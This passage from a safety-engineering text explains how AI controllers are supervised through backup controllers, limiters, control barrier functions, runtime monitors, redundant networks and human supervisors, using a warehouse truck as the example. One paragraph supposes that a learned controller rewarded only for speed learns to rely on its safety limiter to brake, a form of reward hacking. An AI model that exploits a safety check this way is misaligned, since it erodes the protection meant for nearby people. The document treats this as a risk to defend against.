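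Clause 10.2 of TR 5469 describes two designs for this kind of programmatic control, in which software or hardware supervises the AI without a person acting. A backup controller takes over when the AI's commands become unsafe. A limiter leaves the AI in charge but confines it to a safety envelope, a set of states or actions within which the equipment stays safe. The Bureau of Indian Standards text allows a developer to combine the two, and describes an architecture that tolerates failures as preferable to improving the AI alone.

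### Simplex, the original backup controller

The backup controller comes from Simplex, an architecture for upgrading industrial control software without stopping production. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) gives the example of a line manager who refused a process improvement that had worked in a pilot plant, because the last attempt to change the control software had shut the process down and cost thousands of dollars. Running the software on three computers and taking a majority vote would not have helped. If engineers upgrade one computer, the other two outvote it, and if they upgrade two, a single bug can bring down the system.

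Simplex pairs a new controller with a simple, trusted one and allows their outputs to differ, as long as both meet the same safety conditions. The 1995 report divides the states of the equipment into operational states, mishap states that cause damage or injury, and hazardous states in between. The safety margin is the shortest distance between an operational state and a mishap. In a demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members inserted bugs into the running control software. According to Sha and colleagues, the changes could improve the control but not degrade it. They do not give the number of trials, so the demonstration illustrates the principle but does not measure how reliable it is.

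*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with the example of sorting a list. A fast but unverified program sorts the list, while a guard prevents it from adding, deleting or altering items. A checker then checks whether the list is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead, so the final result is correct whatever the fast program does.

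Control commands are harder to check, because often nobody can say whether a particular command is correct. Simplex uses a weaker test and accepts a command if the resulting state would still be within the stability margin. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex, highly optimised normal flight controller and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the region where the secondary one could fly it stably. The equivalent rule for the truck allows any AI command that would still leave ordinary braking able to prevent a collision.

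Sha lists three properties to verify: faults in the complex software must not corrupt the simple component, the simple component must run on time, and it must work correctly despite the faults the designers assumed. Timing is easy to neglect on a shared computer. The 1995 report suggests giving the safety software a higher priority than the application, or measuring how much processor time the application uses.

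### Runtime assurance in aviation

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, turns this design, which it calls runtime assurance, into requirements for uncrewed aircraft. It applies to functions that lack the usual evidence for certification, including machine learning and commercial products whose source code is unavailable. The paper *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and other members of the working group, traces the method to Simplex publications of 1998 and 2001, although the 1995 report is older.

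The last column below applies the standard's components to the truck.

| Component | Task | On the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the normal work without assurance of its own | Learned controller |
| Input manager | Checks data before the other protective components use them | Rejects scans that are incomplete or contradict the wheel sensors |
| Safety monitor | Decides when the complex function must give up control | Calculates whether the truck can still stop |
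| Switch | Passes on commands from exactly one source | Selects the learned controller or the brakes |
| Recovery function | Keeps the equipment in a safe state | Full braking |

The designer sets an outer bound and, inside it, a threshold that triggers the recovery function. If the system still crosses the bound, the protection has failed. For the truck, the bound is contact with a person. At 2 m/s, the truck needs 2.6 m to stop, so the threshold must be at least that distance. Allowances of 10 cm for movement between scans and 30 cm for measurement error would raise it to 3.0 m. ASTM requires the designer to account for every delay from the sensor's input to the end of the recovery.

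The protection covers only conditions in which both the monitor and the recovery function work. If the truck's scanner fails only in a foggy cold store and its brakes lack grip only on a ramp, the learned controller is not allowed to drive in either place. The standard prohibits operation outside the calculated coverage, so the developer has to improve the scanner and brakes or keep the truck out of those places.

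Runtime assurance requires proof of safety for the components around the AI instead of for the AI itself. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, these components need the same assurance level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. On the truck, the scanner, monitor, switch and brakes together have to meet the target of one dangerous failure in a million hours. The learned controller is then outside the safety function. It is at usage level C because its driving still affects how often the truck has to brake for someone.

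The main benefit is that the developer could retrain the controller without repeating millions of test encounters, because F3269 is meant to allow upgrades of the complex function with little change to the original approval. A new version could still trigger the brakes more often than the old one, so the developer should compare the two before release. ASTM also warns designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function.

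### Calculating the truck's margin

The truck's monitor needs a formula for deciding whether the truck can still stop:

h = d − v²/(2a) − vτ

Here d is the distance to the person, v is the speed, a is the braking rate and τ is the reaction time. The second term is the braking distance, and the third is how far the truck travels before the brakes act. The margin h is the distance that would remain between the truck and the person if the truck began an emergency stop now.

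With the truck's values of a = 1 m/s² and τ = 0.3 s, stopping from 2 m/s takes 2.6 m. If the person is 4.6 m away, the margin is 2.0 m. If the person is 2.0 m away, the margin is −0.6 m, so the truck cannot stop in time.

Setting h to zero and solving for v gives the highest safe speed at any distance:

v = √(a²τ² + 2ad) − aτ

For a person 2.0 m away, this is √(0.09 + 4) − 0.3, or about 1.7 m/s. At 1.0 m it is about 1.1 m/s, and at 0.5 m about 0.7 m/s.

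A backup controller can use this formula directly. It does nothing until h falls to the threshold, then brakes fully. This is simple to verify, but each intervention is a hard stop, which may shift the load. A limiter can slow the truck earlier and more gently.

### Why a fixed cap is not enough

The simplest limiter puts a fixed cap on the AI's output. TR 5469 considers limits on the output alone usually inappropriate for a system that cannot change its state instantly. Suppose the limiter caps the truck's acceleration at 0.5 m/s². A command of zero acceleration is within the cap, but a truck already moving at 2 m/s would keep that speed and hit the person.

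Capping the commanded speed has the same weakness. If the limiter caps the command at 0.5 m/s when a person is within 2 m, the truck still takes time to slow down. Even with full braking, it hits the person at about 1.1 m/s.

A permanent speed limit works if it is low enough for the truck to stop within the shortest distance at which anyone might appear. If people can step out from behind a rack 1 m ahead, the truck must never exceed 1.1 m/s, little more than half its normal speed, even in a long, empty aisle.

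### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function makes the limit depend on the state of the equipment. The designer chooses a quantity that is positive while the equipment is safe, such as the truck's margin h, and limits how fast it may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

The designer chooses the constant γ, a rate per second. The margin h may shrink quickly when it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all when it is zero. If h starts at a value h₀ above zero and every command satisfies this condition, h cannot fall below h₀e^(−γt) after t seconds. With γ = 1 and an initial margin of 2.0 m, at least about 0.74 m remains after one second and 0.27 m after two.

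To turn the condition into a limit on the AI, let u be the acceleration that the AI commands, with negative values for braking. If the person stands still, d shrinks at the rate v, and v changes at the rate u. The margin therefore changes at the rate −v − (v/a + τ)u, so the limiter may allow only

u ≤ (γh − v) ÷ (v/a + τ)

The table gives the resulting limits for γ = 1.

| Distance to person | Speed | Margin h | Highest permitted acceleration |
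|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 m | 2 m/s | 3.4 m | 0.61 m/s² |
| 4.6 m | 2 m/s | 2.0 m | 0 |
| 3.6 m | 2 m/s | 1.0 m | −0.43 m/s² |
| 1.8 m | 1 m/s | 1.0 m | 0 |
| 2.0 m | 2 m/s | −0.6 m | −1.13 m/s² |

At 4.6 m, the truck may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 3.6 m, it must brake at 0.43 m/s² or more if it is still travelling at 2 m/s. The limiter passes on any command that meets the condition and replaces any other command with the nearest one that does. It would rarely change the commands of a controller that already drives cautiously near people.

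The value of γ determines how early the limiter acts. At 2 m/s, with γ = 1, the truck has to start slowing 4.6 m from the person. With γ = 4, it can start at 3.1 m but then has to brake much harder. The formula also treats each command as taking effect immediately and relies on the vτ term to cover the delay. The developer should therefore test the limiter with the truck's real delay, particularly if γ is large.

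The last row of the table requires more braking than the truck's 1 m/s². This can happen when someone steps out 2 m ahead, and then no limiter can prevent contact. TR 5469 notes that barrier methods do not actively steer a system back toward safety, and suggests using them to trigger a conventional backup controller. On the truck, the limiter would handle ordinary encounters, and full braking would take over if the margin became too small.

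### The F-16's record

The best-known system of this kind in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighter aircraft. It compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital terrain map and starts a recovery at the last instant, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is heading clear of nearby terrain. An appendix to F3269 uses ground collision avoidance as its model example, with the pilot as the unassured complex function. Even a licensed pilot can become disoriented or lose consciousness in a tight turn.

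Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. Before the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service, the test team completed 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. The system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The manufacturer's page, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. In one case, a pilot lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre and the system rolled the aircraft upright, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*.

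These rescues are good evidence that a backup controller can work when there is little time and little margin for error. They are weaker evidence of its reliability, because a count of successes leaves out the times the system failed or intervened needlessly. Both counts also come from organisations that developed the system.

The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98% of such fatal crashes. If so, one in 50 still happens, a risk reduction factor of 50, which would fall in the SIL 1 band for a safety function in low-demand mode. The 1,600 test recoveries might support a stronger claim for the manoeuvres they covered. If all of them succeeded, the zero-failure rule would put the probability of failure below about 0.2%, in the SIL 2 band. The two figures are compatible, because the 98% may also reflect crashes in conditions the system does not cover.

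A learned controller could trigger its limiter more often than a pilot does. Pilots try to avoid the ground themselves, so the system seldom has to act. If the truck's controller trains with the limiter switched on and is rewarded only for speed, it may learn to drive at 2 m/s toward everyone and rely on the limiter to brake. The limiter would then act at every encounter, 17,520 times a year, instead of only when the controller makes a mistake. The developer can discourage this by penalising limiter interventions during training, and should count them for each version of the controller.

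### Limits that are too tight, and needless interventions

TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict an AI so much that its behaviour mimics the limiter. This could happen to the truck if its developer combined several cautious assumptions. Suppose the developer designs the limiter for a floor so slippery that braking falls to 0.7 m/s², and for every person walking toward the truck at 1.5 m/s. Stopping from 2 m/s then takes 3.2 s and 3.5 m, during which the person covers another 4.7 m. The truck would need more than 8 m of clearance to drive at full speed. In a busy warehouse it would nearly always travel at the limiter's maximum speed, so a very simple program could drive it equally well.

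One remedy is to vary the limits with conditions the truck can measure reliably. It could use the lower braking rate only in wet areas, and a lower speed only near blind corners. The developer should also run a simple conventional controller with the same limiter. If the AI moves no more pallets per hour than the simple controller, it adds complexity without a benefit.

Tight limits also cause needless interventions. At a threshold of 3.5 m, the truck would brake for people crossing the aisle 3 m ahead who would be gone before it arrived. It could also brake for plastic film hanging from a pallet. Frequent hard stops can damage loads and tempt staff to override the limiter. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter fleet, requires Auto GCAS to activate only when necessary. This helps explain why the system waits until the last instant, but waiting also leaves little room for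 error in the terrain map or the aircraft's position.

ASTM recommends specifying an acceptable rate of false alarms and choosing a threshold that meets it. It also recommends preventing rapid switching back and forth, which engineers call chattering. If the truck follows a worker who is walking slightly slower, it might brake at 3.0 m, return control to the AI at 3.1 m, speed up and brake again a few seconds later. Returning control only at 4 m would prevent most of this switching. The truck would lose a little time, but it would still brake at 3.0 m, so the protection would not be weaker.

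### Shared sensors and wrong models

A limiter is only as reliable as its distance measurement, so the truck's limiter needs a scanner separate from the camera network that the learned controller uses. If the limiter took its distance from that network, it would not account for a person the network missed. It would then calculate a large margin and allow full speed, which would make the network part of the safety function again.

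F3269 requires the protective components to use only assured data, and the input manager must check all data for consistency. For example, when a machine is driving straight towards a stationary object at 2 m/s, the measured distance should shrink by 20 cm every tenth of a second. If it stays the same while the wheels turn, the scanner may be repeating an old measurement. Such checks can expose a frozen or implausible signal, but they cannot detect a person who appears in none of the data.

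A Taiwanese accident illustrates the problem of a shared data source. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reports that a pilot and his aircraft disappeared on a night mission in January 2026. He had reported a mission computer fault that kept him from seeing his flight path or determining his altitude. The aircraft did not have Auto GCAS, and the air force called for faster installation. A former F-16 instructor quoted in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) warned against blaming its absence, because the system takes its data from the mission computer and cannot act if that computer fails. This is an expert's view of the design, not an accident investigation's finding, but a designer would have to examine the dependence he describes.

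The accident also shows how hard it can be to add a backup controller later. Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight controls, and FlightGlobal reports that installing Auto GCAS on them requires new wiring, structural work and a special flight control computer. A truck buyer could face a smaller version of this problem if the supplier's brake controller accepts commands only from the driving software, because the limiter would have no independent way to stop the truck.

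Even with perfect sensors, the limiter can fail if its physical model is wrong, because the proof that h stays positive assumes that the equations describe the real truck. Three plausible errors would break that assumption.

| Assumption in the formula | What happens instead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes achieve 1 m/s² | They achieve 0.7 m/s² on a wet floor | A truck that starts to stop from 2 m/s at 2.6 m hits the person at 1.1 m/s |
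| The speed stays constant during the reaction time | The truck is accelerating at 0.5 m/s² | At 1.7 m/s it needs about 2.3 m to stop instead of 2.0 m |
| The person stands still | The person walks toward the truck at 1.5 m/s | Stopping from 2 m/s requires about 6 m instead of 2.6 m |

The second error is the easiest to correct, because the developer can include the truck's maximum acceleration in the calculation. For the first, the truck can measure its braking rate at every routine stop and use the lowest recent value, with a further allowance for wet floors. The third is the most difficult, since assuming that everyone might walk toward the truck would make the limits too tight again. Separate aisles for people would reduce that risk without a more complex formula.

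### When there is no safe state to fall back to

The truck is normally safe when stopped, but many machines have no safe stopped state. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and the inverted pendulum falls over if its controller switches off. Simplex therefore includes a separate safety controller for equipment that does not fail safely. TR 5469 adds that the system must switch to the backup controller while it can still reach a safe state, because otherwise inertia or instability may carry it into danger even after the backup controller takes over.

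Even the truck can lose its safe state when it carries a heavy load raised high, because full braking might tip it over. The backup controller may then have to brake at 0.5 m/s², and stopping from 2 m/s takes 4.6 m. That is the distance at which people first become visible in the earlier example, so no margin remains. From 1 m/s, the truck needs only 1.3 m to stop. The limiter has to enforce this lower speed whenever the load is high, before anyone appears, because slowing down afterwards may take too long.

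Sometimes the fallback can only reduce the harm. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German project for uncrewed cargo aircraft that fly over unpopulated land. If an aircraft leaves its permitted area, the protective system ends the flight before the aircraft can reach a populated area. The aircraft is lost, but people on the ground are protected. F3269 allows several recovery functions and requires a priority scheme for choosing among them, for example by selecting the one with the lowest risk.

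A truck can also keep moving after control is taken away from the AI. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a conceptual proposal for supervising autonomous robots, separates withdrawing a system's authority from physically stopping it. If the truck's learned controller behaves erratically in front of a fire exit, a simple controller could drive the truck slowly to a parking bay, with the scanner still active, instead of leaving it in the way. The simple controller needs its own safety evidence because it now has to steer as well as brake. If the developer cannot supply that evidence, the truck should not use the learned controller on routes where stopping could block an exit.

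## Detecting when an AI output should not be used

The truck's limiter works because a laser scanner gives it a distance that simple software can use. The network that detects people is harder to supervise, because no formula can confirm that the aisle is empty when the network outputs "no person". The developer can instead add a runtime monitor, a component that checks for signs of an unreliable output during operation and triggers a response such as braking.

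Clause 10.2.2 of TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards text) describes monitors for a network's inputs, outputs and internal signals. A monitor may also use AI, but the developer then has to consider how independent the monitor is of the network. If both were trained on the same images, they may have the same gaps.

### Checking the inputs

An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data used to train and test a network, so nobody knows how well the network handles it. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built a simple detector of such inputs for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The detector measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges. For each property, the engineers set limits that exclude the most extreme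 values in the training images, for example the most extreme 1%. An image outside any of these limits counts as out-of-distribution.

If the limit on each of the four properties excludes 1% of ordinary images, and the properties are independent, the monitor rejects 3.9% of ordinary images in total.

Such a monitor would detect a failed lamp or a badly overexposed image. It would probably miss a worker crouching behind a pallet in normal light, because the image as a whole looks ordinary. More complex detectors compare the content of images, but their test results are hard to interpret. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, warns that performance depends heavily on which unfamiliar samples the testers choose. A detector that flags 95% of smoky images may flag a much smaller share of images showing people in unusual clothing.

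A related check uses other sensors to confirm that the system is within its intended conditions. The truck could measure the light level with a light meter and check its position in the warehouse. These checks are easy to verify, but the network can still fail when every condition is met.

Some changes can only be detected over many images. In data drift, the inputs gradually or suddenly stop resembling the training data, for example after a technician replaces the camera sensor. If 1% of images triggered an alarm at release and 3% do a month later, something has changed, even if each alarm on its own provides little information.

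In concept drift, the correct output for a given input changes. Suppose the developer trained the network to output "clear" when nobody is within 2.6 m, and the operator then raises the truck's speed to 2.5 m/s. The truck now needs 3.9 m to stop, so "clear" is wrong when someone is 3 m away. The images look the same as before, so an input monitor cannot detect the change.

### Checking the outputs

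An output monitor compares results with known bounds or with a physical model, much as the input manager checks the scanner's distances. The network's outputs need a wider allowance because people move. Between two images, a person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 15 cm while the truck covers 20 cm, so someone standing or walking in the aisle 4 m ahead must be between 3.65 m and 3.95 m away in the next image. If the detection vanishes or jumps to 6 m, at least one output is wrong. Engineers can derive these limits from physics and add an allowance for measurement error, so they are easier to justify than statistical limits.

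These rules do not catch consistent mistakes. If the network never detects a person, there is no earlier position to compare with. If it identifies a crouching worker as a carton in all ten images, the carton's positions match those expected of a stationary object.

### Looking inside the network

Many networks convert their raw scores into confidence values that add up to 100%. With a score of 5 for "no person" and 0 for "person", the usual formula gives e⁵ ÷ (e⁵ + 1), or 99.3% confidence that nobody is there. This value only compares the two options and doesn't measure whether the image resembles anything the network learned. Someone carrying a large box may show few of the features that the network associates with people, so "no person" scores much higher. TR 5469 warns that classifiers often fail silently in this way, giving confident but incorrect outputs.

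Developers can calibrate a model's confidence scores so that, on test images, outputs with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time. Because this rate is an average, all 100 errors among 10,000 such outputs could involve crouching people.

Another way to estimate uncertainty is to run several networks, or one network several times with different random parts switched off, and measure how much the results differ. This can expose borderline cases, but if all the versions have the same gap in their training, they will give the same wrong answer.

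A monitor can also examine neuron activity. Dario and colleagues recorded the values in the runway network's last internal layer for correct detections in the training images, then grouped them into boxes that mark the usual ranges. Values outside every box trigger an alarm. This approach is a problem for the truck because the monitor examines the values behind each detection, and it has none to examine when the network detects nobody.

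For any internal signal, the developer can set the threshold using images that the network handled correctly. If the developer ranks 10,000 of these images by how unusual the signal is and sets the threshold just above the lowest 9,900, about 1% of correct outputs will trigger false alarms. A lower threshold catches more errors but also rejects more correct outputs.

### Why most alarms are false

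A false-alarm rate of 1% is impractical on the truck. Its camera delivers 36,000 images an hour, so the monitor raises about 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. If 1 image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, 3.6 unfamiliar images arrive each hour. A monitor that catches 95% of them raises about 3.4 real alarms an hour, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000.

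Braking at every alarm would make the truck useless, and sending the alarms to a person would create other problems. The usual remedy is to filter the alarms, for example by responding only after three flagged images in a row. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about once every 28 hours. The filter would delay the response by 0.2 s, during which the truck travels 40 cm.

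But successive images are nearly identical. If a reflection on the floor triggers a false alarm in one image, it will probably do so in the next. Suppose the chance of another alarm after a false one is 80%. The 360 false alarms then come in about 72 episodes of five images on average, and 46 of these last at least three images, so the truck brakes needlessly 46 times an hour. That is over a thousand times the rate calculated by assuming that false alarms are independent.

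A longer filter doesn't solve this because it delays braking. Reducing needless braking to once an hour would require about 20 flagged images in a row, which takes two seconds, and the truck would travel 4 m in that time. It is better to find the causes of repeated false alarms, such as the reflective floor, and add images of them to the training data. The truck could also slow down at the first alarm, which is less disruptive than a full stop.

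### What monitors achieved on runway images

Dario and colleagues tested their monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. They counted an output as wrong if the network missed the runway, marked it too inaccurately or detected a runway that wasn't there. The percentages below are shares of all images, except those in the last column, which can be calculated from the others.

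| Monitor | Wrong outputs caught | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Intended flight conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar images | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Neuron activity | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together roughly halve the number of wrong outputs that get through, but mainly by rejecting 41% of all images. Rejecting the same share at random would have let through wrong outputs for 12.0% of all images, instead of 10.5%. The accepted outputs are therefore hardly more trustworthy than the network's outputs without monitors. The monitor for unfamiliar images does little better than chance at detecting wrong outputs on this test, because the network handled many unfamiliar images correctly.

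The monitor for unfamiliar images did much better when the researchers damaged the images. With heavy noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, and this monitor rejected every image, while the neuron-activity monitor caught only about one in 17 of the errors. But a medium level of frosted blur, perhaps comparable to condensation on the truck's lens in a cold store, raised the network's error rate to 39%, and the monitor for unfamiliar images caught less than a sixth of those errors. A developer should therefore test a monitor separately on each hazard from the hazard analysis. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like theirs still reject too many correct outputs for use in safety-critical systems.

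### The FAME study and its claim about certification

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) reports a more favourable result for an output monitor. In its framework, FAME, engineers write safety rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for how measured values may change over time. A tool then turns each rule into a small monitoring program. Yang and Wang tested one rule on a network that detects pedestrians in a driving simulator. The rule requires that, while an object classified as a pedestrian is within 30 m, the network's confidence in that classification is above 0.8 in at least 90% of images.

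In 100 difficult runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network failed 31 times without warning, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs. In one difficult run, glare from a low sun made the network lose a pedestrian for 12 images in a row. The monitor caught this because a pedestrian so close could not have disappeared.

These numbers are small, so at 95% confidence the true detection rate could be as low as 79%. Yang and Wang calculate that the false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% per run. If each of the truck's encounters counts as a run, that would be one false alarm every 14 hours. That rate would be tolerable, but the ordinary runs had clear visibility, which a warehouse may not have.

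The study also judged the network by the same rule that the monitor enforces. The 29 detections show that the monitor applies its rule well, but they are weaker evidence that it catches dangerous errors in general. For example, it missed two failures in which the network had confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a rule that the network must not output "statue" when the object is a pedestrian. The monitor could not apply this rule in service, because the object's true identity is available in a simulator but not on the road.

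Yang and Wang describe FAME as a "practical, certifiable pathway". They argue that under ISO 26262, a developer could split an ASIL D requirement, the strictest automotive level, between the network and a monitor that meets only ASIL B. Their study doesn't establish this.

- **Independence.** The argument needs a safety mechanism that is independent of the network, but this monitor relies on the network's own detections. If the network never detects a pedestrian, the rule never applies.
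- **Strength of the protection.** The monitor missed 2 of 31 failures, or 6.5%. On the low-demand scale of IEC 61508, that is in the SIL 1 band, and the lower limit of 79% detection would not even reach SIL 1.
- **The rest of the requirement.** Dividing a requirement leaves the network with its own share, and the study provides no evidence that the network could meet it.
- **The response.** The experiment measured detection, but not whether the vehicle then reached a safe state in time.

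The study reports no assessment by a certification body. Yang and Wang acknowledge that it covers one simulator, one network and one family of rules, and that a monitor is only as good as its specifications. Engineers can verify the monitor's code much more easily than a network, and it used under 0.1% of the network's processor time. The monitor is therefore a sensible additional diagnostic for the truck, but it can't replace evidence that the network detects people.

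### Using several networks and a vote

A second network can detect a person that the first one missed, which an output monitor cannot do. Suppose two networks each miss 1 person in 1,000, and the truck stops if either detects someone. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in a million encounters, which is still twice the truck's limit of one in two million.

In a common-cause failure, one cause defeats several safeguards at once. If a tenth of each network's misses have a shared cause, such as dim light, both networks miss the same person about once in 10,000 encounters, which is 200 times the limit.

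With three networks, the developer also has to choose a voting rule.

| The truck stops if | Missed people, independent misses | Missed people, a tenth of misses shared by all three | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any network detects a person | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | Most |
| At least two do | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 9,800 | Fewer |
| All three do | 1 in 330 | 1 in 360 | Fewest |

Requiring all three networks to agree before the truck stops is wrong for this purpose, because a single miss lets the truck drive on. The choice between stopping when one network signals and stopping when two do depends on how independent the networks are. When their failures share causes to this degree, waiting for a second network adds almost no risk and avoids many false stops.

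TR 5469 lists several ways to make networks differ. The examples below apply them to the truck and add a shared cause of failure that may remain.

| Source of diversity | On the truck | Shared cause that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Development teams | Two suppliers | Both overlook the same case in a vague requirement |
| Labelling rules | One set marks whole people, the other any visible limb | Annotators overlook people in dark images |
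| Problem formulation | One network detects people, the other free floor | Both need a clear image |
| Training data | Images from different warehouses | Neither warehouse has people in wheelchairs |
| AI technology | Two different network designs | Both learn from the same images |
| Hardware | Two computers | Identical networks make identical mistakes |
| Sensors | A camera and a laser scanner | A rack hides the person from both |
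| Self-checks | Image quality and signal timing | Neither reveals a gap in training |

### How often real models make the same errors

Early measurements of the most obvious approach, using different designs, were discouraging. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) measured how often two image classifiers were both right or both wrong, and corrected for chance. The resulting value, kappa, is 0 if the classifiers match only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always match. If two networks have the same low error rate, kappa is roughly the share of one network's errors that the other repeats.

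The highest value was 0.79, for two networks from different families with 18 and 121 layers. At that level, two networks that each miss 1 person in 1,000 would both miss the same person about once in 1,260 encounters, so the second would add very little protection. The test used line drawings, on which such networks make many errors, so the overlap may differ for the rare misses of a good detector.

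More recent results for object detectors are better, but the errors are still far from independent. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) compared seven detectors on images from a driving simulator, counting both missed objects and false detections. When both detectors came from the YOLO family, a widely used series of similar designs, both were wrong in about 15% of cases. In the most complementary pair, which combined two different designs, both were wrong in about 7%. If the errors had been independent, both detectors would have been wrong in about 4% of cases for either kind of pair.

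Nagao and Machida also gave one detector images from up to five cameras, mounted within 60 cm of the vehicle's centre line. With five cameras, the detector was wrong in every view in 9.7% of cases, whereas five different detectors using one camera were all wrong in 4.4%. Moving the truck's second camera slightly to one side would therefore help less than choosing a different detector design.

Training models on different data can help more than using different designs. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found that when models of the same design were trained on very different images, their errors overlapped less than those of two different designs trained on the same images. Changing only the training method had much less effect. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) found that networks trained without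 labels made errors on the same images as conventionally trained ones.

Running the same model again is the weakest form of redundancy. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six vision-language models three times each on tracing paths through 300 images. Agreement between runs of the same model, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. Repeating a calculation on a truck's computer can reveal a temporary hardware fault, but a network that missed a person the first time will usually miss them again.

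Higher accuracy may even increase the overlap in errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models were both wrong, more accurate models gave the same answer more often. If this also holds for detectors, improving both of the truck's networks would reduce their total misses but increase the share of misses they have in common.

Diverse software can also fail together. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with programs written by AI agents. Of a million inputs, 429 made at least two of the 48 accepted programs fail, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs had the same geometric mistake, even though different agents had written them in different languages.

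Groups of three programs that voted still did better on average, with 131 failures compared with 387 for single programs, although the worst groups failed 419 times. But more than half of the single programs' failures came from one bad version, which the other two members of a group could outvote. Without that version, single programs averaged 173 failures. Voting therefore protects well against one faulty version, but much less well against a mistake that most versions share.

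The developer should measure how often the truck's own two networks miss the same person, because published values for this overlap depend on the task. If 100 trucks run both networks in the background while conventional scanners stop the trucks, they will meet 30,000 people in 150 hours, and each network will miss about 30 of them. If the networks never miss the same person, the developer can use the zero-failure rule to claim a joint miss rate below 1 in 10,000. That bound is still far above the truck's limit.

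## Deciding whether a human supervisor reduces the risk

A runtime monitor that is too unreliable to stop the truck by itself can alert a person instead. But at the earlier example's rate of 360 false alarms an hour, a supervisor who spends ten seconds on each would be fully occupied by a single truck.

Clause 8.2 of TR 5469 describes two tasks for human supervisors: approving a system's decisions and intervening in critical situations. The Bureau of Indian Standards text warns that such supervision sometimes fails to reduce the risk enough and can add new risks. In its example, a self-driving car slows down on black ice. The driver doesn't notice the ice, doesn't know why the car has slowed, and takes over.

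A developer can estimate whether adding a supervisor prevents more dangerous events than it causes. Suppose the truck's supervisor catches nine in ten of the network's dangerous failures but also intervenes needlessly once every 100 hours. Suppose also that one in 10,000 needless interventions creates a new danger, for example when a sudden stop tips a raised load. The figures below are dangerous events per million hours.

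| The truck's network | Without a supervisor | Supervisor prevents | Supervisor adds | Total with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects 99% of people in time | 20,000 | 18,000 | 1 | 2,001 |
| Fails ten times as often as the target allows | 10 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Just meets the target | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |

With the worst network, the supervisor makes the truck much safer, but the truck still exceeds its limit by a factor of 2,000. With the best network, the supervisor makes the truck slightly more dangerous.

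### Approving, watching and setting rules

Whether a supervisor reduces the risk depends on what the supervisor does. Nobody can approve every decision of a network that checks ten images a second, but a person could approve each restart after a truck has stopped for someone. In a fleet of 100 trucks, that means a request every 18 seconds. If the supervisor wrongly releases a truck once in 10,000 requests, each truck's rate of wrongful releases is 200 times its limit. A truck should therefore restart only if the supervisor approves and the laser scanner detects nothing in its path.

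Watching and intervening requires less work but much faster reactions. When a person comes into view 4.6 m ahead, the supervisor has the same one second as the network to notice that the truck isn't braking and press the stop button. If the supervisor takes 1.5 s, which is optimistic after hours of inactivity, the truck travels 3 m before the supervisor presses the button, and it hits the person at about 1.4 m/s. At half speed, the supervisor would have 3.8 s to react.

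Setting rules beforehand avoids this time pressure. A warehouse manager might close an aisle to trucks during stocktaking or limit them to 1 m/s near the canteen, and each truck's limiter would enforce the rule. The manager can ask colleagues first, or use the kind of "what if" simulation that TR 5469 suggests for supervisors. Rules can't cover situations that nobody foresaw, and a mistaken rule affects every truck at once. Even so, for a machine as fast as the truck, human judgement probably contributes most in setting the rules.

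### What Article 14 and the new standards require

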